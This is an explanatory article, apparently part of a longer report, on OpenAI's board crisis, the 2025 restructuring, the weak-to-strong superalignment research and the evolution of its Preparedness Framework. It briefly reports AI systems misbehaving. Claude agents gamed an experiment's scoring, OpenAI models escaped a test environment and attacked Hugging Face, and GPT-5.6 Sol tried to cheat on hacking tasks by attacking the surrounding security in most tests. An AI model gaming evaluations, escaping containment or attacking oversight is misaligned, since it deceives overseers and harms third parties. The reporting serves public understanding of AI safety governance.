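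Some employees felt strongly about Altman. Brockman and the three researchers resigned on the first day, before Microsoft had made any offers, and hundreds of employees posted hearts online in support of Altman's return. But signing the employee letter was a poor measure of loyalty to him, since Murati and Sutskever both did so. With about 97% of the company signing, anyone who didn't was easy to identify, and Toner later said that many employees feared retaliation if they did not support Altman.

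The employees' threat to walk out seems to have brought Altman back, and Microsoft's offer to hire them made the threat credible. So many joined in out of loyalty and financial interest. Almost nobody argued the board's side because the board had planned poorly and stayed silent.

### The new board

Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chairman. Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, also joined the board, and D'Angelo stayed on from the previous one. According to Fortune (2023), Taylor promised a larger and more diverse board and better governance procedures.

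Nadella called for governance changes on November 20 but did not make clear whether he wanted Microsoft to have its own directors (Jones, 2023, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance changes*). Microsoft got an observer, who could attend board meetings but not vote, and gave up that seat in July 2024. Its informal influence may have been greater. Musk's lawyers showed the jury texts in which Nadella and Altman discussed who should join the new board. Altman and OpenAI's largest investor therefore both had a say in choosing the board that would supervise Altman, which is roughly what OpenAI's founders had designed the charity to prevent.

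Altman returned to the board in March 2024, when the WilmerHale review ended. Three new directors joined with him: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who had run the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, the head of Instacart. Later directors included the retired general Paul Nakasone, the computer scientist Zico Kolter and the investor Adebayo Ogunlesi. Summers resigned in November 2025 after the release of his emails with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Of the four directors who fired Altman, only D'Angelo is still on the board.

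### The 2025 restructuring

OpenAI's attempt to change its structure began with Altman's firing and return, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. In December 2024 the company proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The corporation would run everything, and the nonprofit would fund work in areas such as health care and education. Under this plan, the nonprofit's board would no longer have the power to fire the chief executive, as it did in 2023.

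The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, objected. OpenAI agreed in 2025 to leave the charity in control, after what the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) calls "engagement and prompting". It completed the restructuring on October 28 that year. The charity is now the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is OpenAI Group PBC.

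The foundation received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion at the time, and Microsoft has 27%. OpenAI abolished the caps on investors' profits, so the foundation lost its claim to all profits above them. In return, it also got a warrant, a right to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had opposed the original plan, points out that outsiders can't tell whether this exchange was fair, because OpenAI has not disclosed the details of the old caps or the size of the warrant. The coalition also worries that the warrant rewards the foundation for favoring speed.

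The foundation controls the company's board through a special class of stock, Class N, which gives it the sole right to appoint directors and the right to remove them. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Orson Aguilar and Catherine Bracy, 2026) notes that the foundation could sell its whole 26% stake and still control the board. But other shareholders can now also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. If votes are proportional to the 2025 stakes, they would need Microsoft's support to do this, but not the foundation's.

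The two attorneys general attached conditions. On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, and a foundation committee can block releases. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the foundation to give the state 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a weakening of the Class N shares. Senior company executives must be available to meet the state's lawyers every quarter. The foundation also had a year to ensure that at least two of its directors were not on the company's board.

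It met that last condition in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had once worked at OpenAI. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the restructuring, puts the foundation's board at 11 members, including the bank executives David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined in July 2026. Only Christiano and Kolter do not also sit on the company's board, so nine of the 11, including Altman, serve on both.

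This overlap is the main weakness of the new arrangement. The foundation can dismiss the company's directors, but most of them also sit on the foundation's own board. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence of it ever imposing its values on the business. The 2023 board did try to impose them, but it lasted less than a week after doing so.

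The critics also point to directors' outside investments. OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after the restructuring agreement, and Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all personally owned shares in Cerebras. A House committee is investigating, and ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to look at Altman's dealings before OpenAI sells shares to the public. By June 2026, OpenAI had filed confidentially for a stock market listing, according to *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026).

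The foundation's holdings were worth about $167 billion on paper at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) cites a New York Times report that it is the largest American charity. The foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, or 0.02% of the value of its holdings, though it had held the new stake for only two months.

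California has meanwhile sued both OpenAI and the charitable foundation that controls it. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state accuses OpenAI of testing dangerous models without proper oversight before its AI agents attacked the hosting site Hugging Face in July 2026. As a defendant, the foundation may have to answer for what happened under its control.

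## What did OpenAI's safety teams produce, and what became of it?

On December 14, 2023, three weeks after Sutskever left the board, the Superalignment team he led with Jan Leike published its best-known paper. The team lasted another five months. On December 18, OpenAI released the Preparedness team's draft safety rules. People now disagree about whether that team still exists.

### Can a weak supervisor train a stronger model?

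OpenAI trained ChatGPT partly by having people rate its answers and reinforcing the kind they rated highly, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This works only if the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) gives the example of a future model that writes a million lines of complicated code. People could not reliably check whether the code was safe to run, so it is unclear what the model would learn from their ratings.

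Nobody had such a model to experiment on, so the team used a small model in place of the human. They trained the small model on a task using correct answers, then had it label new examples. They trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers to see how well it could do.

Weak-to-strong generalization is when a large model does better than the small model whose labels it was trained on. The researchers hoped that the large model could already do the task because of its earlier training on huge amounts of text, and that even bad labels would be enough to show it which task to do. The risk was that it might just copy the small model's mistakes, since the training rewards that.

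The team measured it by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (strong ceiling − weak teacher)

Suppose the small teacher gets 60% of questions right, the student trained on its labels gets 75%, and the large model trained on correct answers gets 80%. The student has closed 15 points of the 20-point gap between the teacher and the large model, so the PGR is 0.75. A PGR of 0 means that the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means that it does as well as the model trained on correct answers. Calculating PGR requires an answer key, so researchers can measure it only on tasks people can already mark, not on the tasks they ultimately care about.

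Burns and colleagues tested models from the GPT-4 family on three kinds of task. The largest model had taken roughly ten million times as much computing to pretrain as the smallest. On 22 standard language datasets, covering subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, plain training on the weak labels recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak teachers, and often over 50% with the largest students. On chess puzzles, where the model had to find the best move, the same training could recover more than 40% of the gap when teacher and student were close in size, but almost none with the smallest teachers. A chain of models, each teaching a slightly bigger one, helped with chess but not much with the other tasks.

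The language results improved a lot with a trick called an auxiliary confidence loss. A loss is the number that training tries to make smaller. Normally it measures how far the student's answers are from the teacher's labels. The team added a second term, which measures how far the student is from its own answer rounded to a firm yes or no:

loss = (1 − α) × distance from the teacher's label + α × distance from the student's own rounded answer

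If the teacher puts the chance of "yes" at 60% and the student puts it at 10%, plain training pulls the student towards 60%, and eventually it changes its answer to match the teacher's. With α at 0.5, the pull is towards the average of 60% and 0%, which is 30%, so the student still answers "no". The student can therefore keep disagreeing when it is right, but the risk is that it can also do so when it is confidently wrong. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this method raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. GPT-4, taught by a model at the level of GPT-2, performed almost as well as GPT-3.5. For smaller students, the method did slightly worse than plain training.

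The third task was reward modeling, where the results were poor. A reward model predicts which of two answers people would prefer, and RLHF uses it to train the chatbot. Plain training on weak labels usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. Extra training on the text of the conversations added 10 to 20 percentage points. The team could reach 30–40% only by also stopping training at the best moment, which they found by looking at the correct answers. This is the most discouraging result in the paper, since reward modeling is the task closest to how companies align their models. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

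They also gave two reasons why even the good results might be too optimistic. First, a future model will probably be very good at predicting what people think, because it will have read so much human writing, so it may easily imitate its human supervisors' mistakes. The GPT-4 models had no such practice at imitating small models, and the larger ones copied their teachers' errors less. Second, the GPT-4 models had probably seen people doing similar tasks in their training text, whereas a superhuman model's best abilities might have no human examples and be harder to draw out.

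### Later tests

Later work has mostly confirmed that the effect is real but fragile. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, tried several ways to improve on plain training, and only a version of the confidence loss showed possible signs of helping consistently. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) analyzes the limits mathematically and finds that the weak teacher has to be fairly accurate, that its confidence has to match its accuracy, and that the student should not train on the teacher's labels for too long.

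Those conditions are hard to guarantee with human teachers, whose mistakes are often systematic. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies biased data, such as data that under-represents some group of people, and proposes retraining the student on the examples it is most confident about. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that students still perform worse than models trained on correct answers, and that wrong but confident labels do much more damage when the new examples differ from the old ones. It proposes using the teacher's internal state to estimate which labels to trust. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) warns of a more worrying possibility, that a misaligned teacher can pass its bad aims on to the student.

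In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two human researchers spent seven days on the problem with a pair of small open models and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude then worked on it for another five days, or 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. But the improvement did not carry over to a production model, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*. Anthropic also found that the Claude agents had gamed the scoring in ways the researchers had not anticipated. The experiment comes close to the Superalignment team's original plan, which was to build an automated researcher and have it do the alignment work, but a high PGR on one pair of small models does not solve the problem.

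### The grants and the end of the team

OpenAI wanted people outside the company to work on this too. *Weak-to-strong generalization*, the blog post about the paper, announced the release of code for the experiments and $10 million in grants. OpenAI and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, funded these "Superalignment Fast Grants". Academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million, and graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half of it a stipend and half for computing and research costs. Applicants did not need experience in alignment, and OpenAI promised to answer within four weeks of the February 2024 deadline.

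In April 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI had fired two of the paper's authors, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. Sutskever and Leike announced in mid-May that they were leaving, and within days OpenAI dissolved their team and spread its work across other research groups. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He joined Anthropic the same month.

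When OpenAI launched the team in July 2023, it publicly promised to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to the problem over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people, that the team had never received anything close to that amount and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

The wording gave OpenAI a lot of leeway. The promise covered 20% of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023, not 20% of whatever it had later. Spread evenly over four years, that would be 5% of the 2023 amount each year, and a shrinking share of the total as OpenAI bought more chips. On that reading, OpenAI was not clearly in breach after ten months. But most people, probably including some of the researchers who joined because of the promise, understood it simply as 20% of OpenAI's computing power, and the company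 got credit for a large commitment. OpenAI also dissolved the team with more than three years left, so there was nobody to claim the rest.

### The Preparedness team and its rules

OpenAI announced its Preparedness team on October 26, 2023, just before a British government summit on AI safety. The team dealt with OpenAI's next models, while the Superalignment team worked on models that did not exist yet. Aleksander Mądry, an MIT professor, led the Preparedness team. He resigned three weeks after the announcement over Altman's firing, then came back.

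The team began with a public contest for ideas about how someone could misuse AI to cause a catastrophe. Ten winners each got $25,000 in credits for OpenAI's API. The winning ideas included setting off a financial crisis, interfering with patients' medicine doses and crashing planes by tampering with radio signals. Roughly 70% of the entrants emphasized that OpenAI's models could make malicious people more persuasive.

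Persuasion became one of the four risks in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), published on December 18. The team was to rate a model "low", "medium", "high" or "critical" on each risk. The top two levels were roughly as follows.

| Risk | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Breaks into well-defended targets without human help, at least when given a detailed strategy | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in all software, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
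| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Helps someone with basic training create a threat, or an expert develop a new one | Helps anyone create a known threat, or an expert develop a highly dangerous new one |
| Persuasion | Matches a "country-wide change agent" | Convinces almost anyone to act against their own interest |
| Model autonomy | Does open-ended AI research tasks that are a real step towards improving itself | Survives and copies itself in the wild, escapes OpenAI's security, or does AI research entirely alone |

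The team was to rate each model twice, without safeguards (pre-mitigation) and with them (post-mitigation). Each rating was the model's worst across four categories. OpenAI could release a model only if its post-mitigation rating was "medium" or below, and could develop it further only if that rating was "high" or below. A "high" pre-mitigation rating also required tighter security against theft. OpenAI promised to repeat the tests whenever the effective computing behind a model more than doubled.

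One of the document's examples shows who decides whether OpenAI can release a model. A newly trained model scores "high" for persuasion risk before safeguards. The Preparedness team includes this in its monthly report to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), the internal group that reviews the evidence. The SAG's chair accepts the finding, so OpenAI may not release the model yet and must protect it from theft, most likely by foreign disinformation groups. The Preparedness team collects proposals for safeguards, and the SAG sends the plan to the chief executive or a delegate, who approves it. The board receives all the paperwork and could reverse the decision, but does not. With the safeguards in place, the model scores "medium" in further tests, an outside auditor confirms the result, and OpenAI can release the model.

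Everyone agrees in both of OpenAI's examples, this one and the one about hacking. In the harder case, where the chief executive wants to release a model that the SAG thinks is dangerous, OpenAI's rules favored the chief executive. Leadership appointed the SAG's members and could make decisions without it, since the SAG was not to have the power to "filibuster". Only the board could overrule the chief executive. OpenAI promised that the board would get the documents without having to ask, which was an improvement, since the previous board had learned of ChatGPT's release from social media. But that board had tried to overrule the chief executive a month earlier, and most of its members had lost their seats.

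Outside critics were more concerned about the tests. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman complained that OpenAI said it was adopting the framework when all the tests were only "illustrative" and the scorecard did not exist yet. Many of the sample results were the placeholder "X%". Zvi Mowshowitz was happier with the framework overall, but wrote in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that the "critical" thresholds seemed too high and that the rules would work only if OpenAI honored their spirit.

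OpenAI had already conceded much of this. It called the thresholds "speculative", labeled the document a beta and promised outside audits, "assuming qualified and effective auditors can be found". It also planned to forecast risks so that safeguards would be ready before a model reached a threshold. For a first draft, this is a fair answer to the complaint about vagueness, but it is a weaker answer on the thresholds, because forecasts help only if someone slows development when the forecasts look bad.

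The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had compressed the Preparedness tests of GPT-4o, which it released that May, into about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams but denied cutting corners.

### From version 2 to Astra

OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee as a further check in May 2024, days after the Superalignment team ended. Altman was one of its first members, which weakened it as a check on his own management. He left that September, and Zico Kolter became chairman of the committee, which had the power to delay releases. It is now part of the OpenAI Foundation and can block releases. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that he could not say whether it had ever stopped one.

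The Preparedness team changed leaders repeatedly. OpenAI moved Mądry to research on AI reasoning in July 2024. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over but had left the role by spring 2025. Altman advertised for a new head in December 2025, then hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic.

OpenAI also revised its *Preparedness Framework* on April 15, 2025. The second version tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It puts some other dangers, such as models copying themselves or evading safeguards, on a list for further research, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The framework no longer covers persuasion, which OpenAI said it would handle through its usage policies and investigations of misuse. Those measures can catch a propagandist who is using a model, but unlike the 2023 rules, they would not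 stop OpenAI from releasing a very persuasive one.

Persuasion, the danger that most of the contest's entrants had named, is partly back among the risks OpenAI lists, largely for legal compliance. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which explains how it complies with new laws in California and Europe and includes "harmful manipulation" among its risk tiers.

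Version 2 also let OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* required that the change not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm and that OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the rival's. One argument for this is that holding back does little good if the same danger is already available elsewhere. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether it met these conditions, while under commercial pressure, and each company could use the last one's relaxed safeguards to justify relaxing its own.

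The new version kept only the "high" and "critical" levels. Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the lower levels had helped people see how close a model was to danger. More seriously, Stein-Perlman pointed out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI had not yet specified what it would do about a "critical" model.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it was developing. Weeks earlier, other OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run for longer. On August 18 it said it was rewriting its safety framework, most of which dated back to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety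 rules post-Hugging Face*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the new monitoring required about 20% extra computing.

The same week, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI flatly denied it. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the company said that its leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Both sides agree that separate senior staff now handle the separate risks, so the dispute is partly about what to call this arrangement. It still matters because the 2023 rules relied on one dedicated team to put all the evidence together and take it to the SAG.

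By September 1 OpenAI had decided that Astra met the "critical" threshold, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and used them to take control of the computer it ran on. It also found two unknown flaws during a test meant to cover known ones. The threshold had become easier to reach since 2023, when it required exploits across "all software projects". It now requires them in "many hardened real-world critical systems".

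In the same post, OpenAI judged Astra safe enough to release, though at first only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities. The company had trained Astra to refuse more requests. In tests designed to trick it into helping with attacks, it refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking tasks on which they could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra never did. These are large improvements, but OpenAI ran the tests itself, and Astra still failed to refuse about one in twelve requests in the first set. OpenAI has since released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

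The framework probably did some good here. It gave OpenAI a threshold to watch for, and the company delayed a major product and publicly explained why. But only 25 days passed between the first warning and the decision that the safeguards were good enough, and OpenAI was still working out what a "critical" model required when it already had one.

The Hugging Face attack also exposed a danger that the 2023 rules had barely covered. Those rules dealt mainly with people misusing a model after its release, and only one sentence required evidence that a "critical" model would not start dangerous tasks on its own. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, OpenAI said it wanted a structured, evidence-based argument about risk before any large reinforcement learning run could continue, and that it was still working on a framework for this. *Managing frontier AI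 risk* followed in November and covers containment during research, monitoring of models that staff use, and safeguards for the public. Neither replaces the Preparedness Framework, whose latest published version, as of early December 2026, appears to be the one from April 2025.
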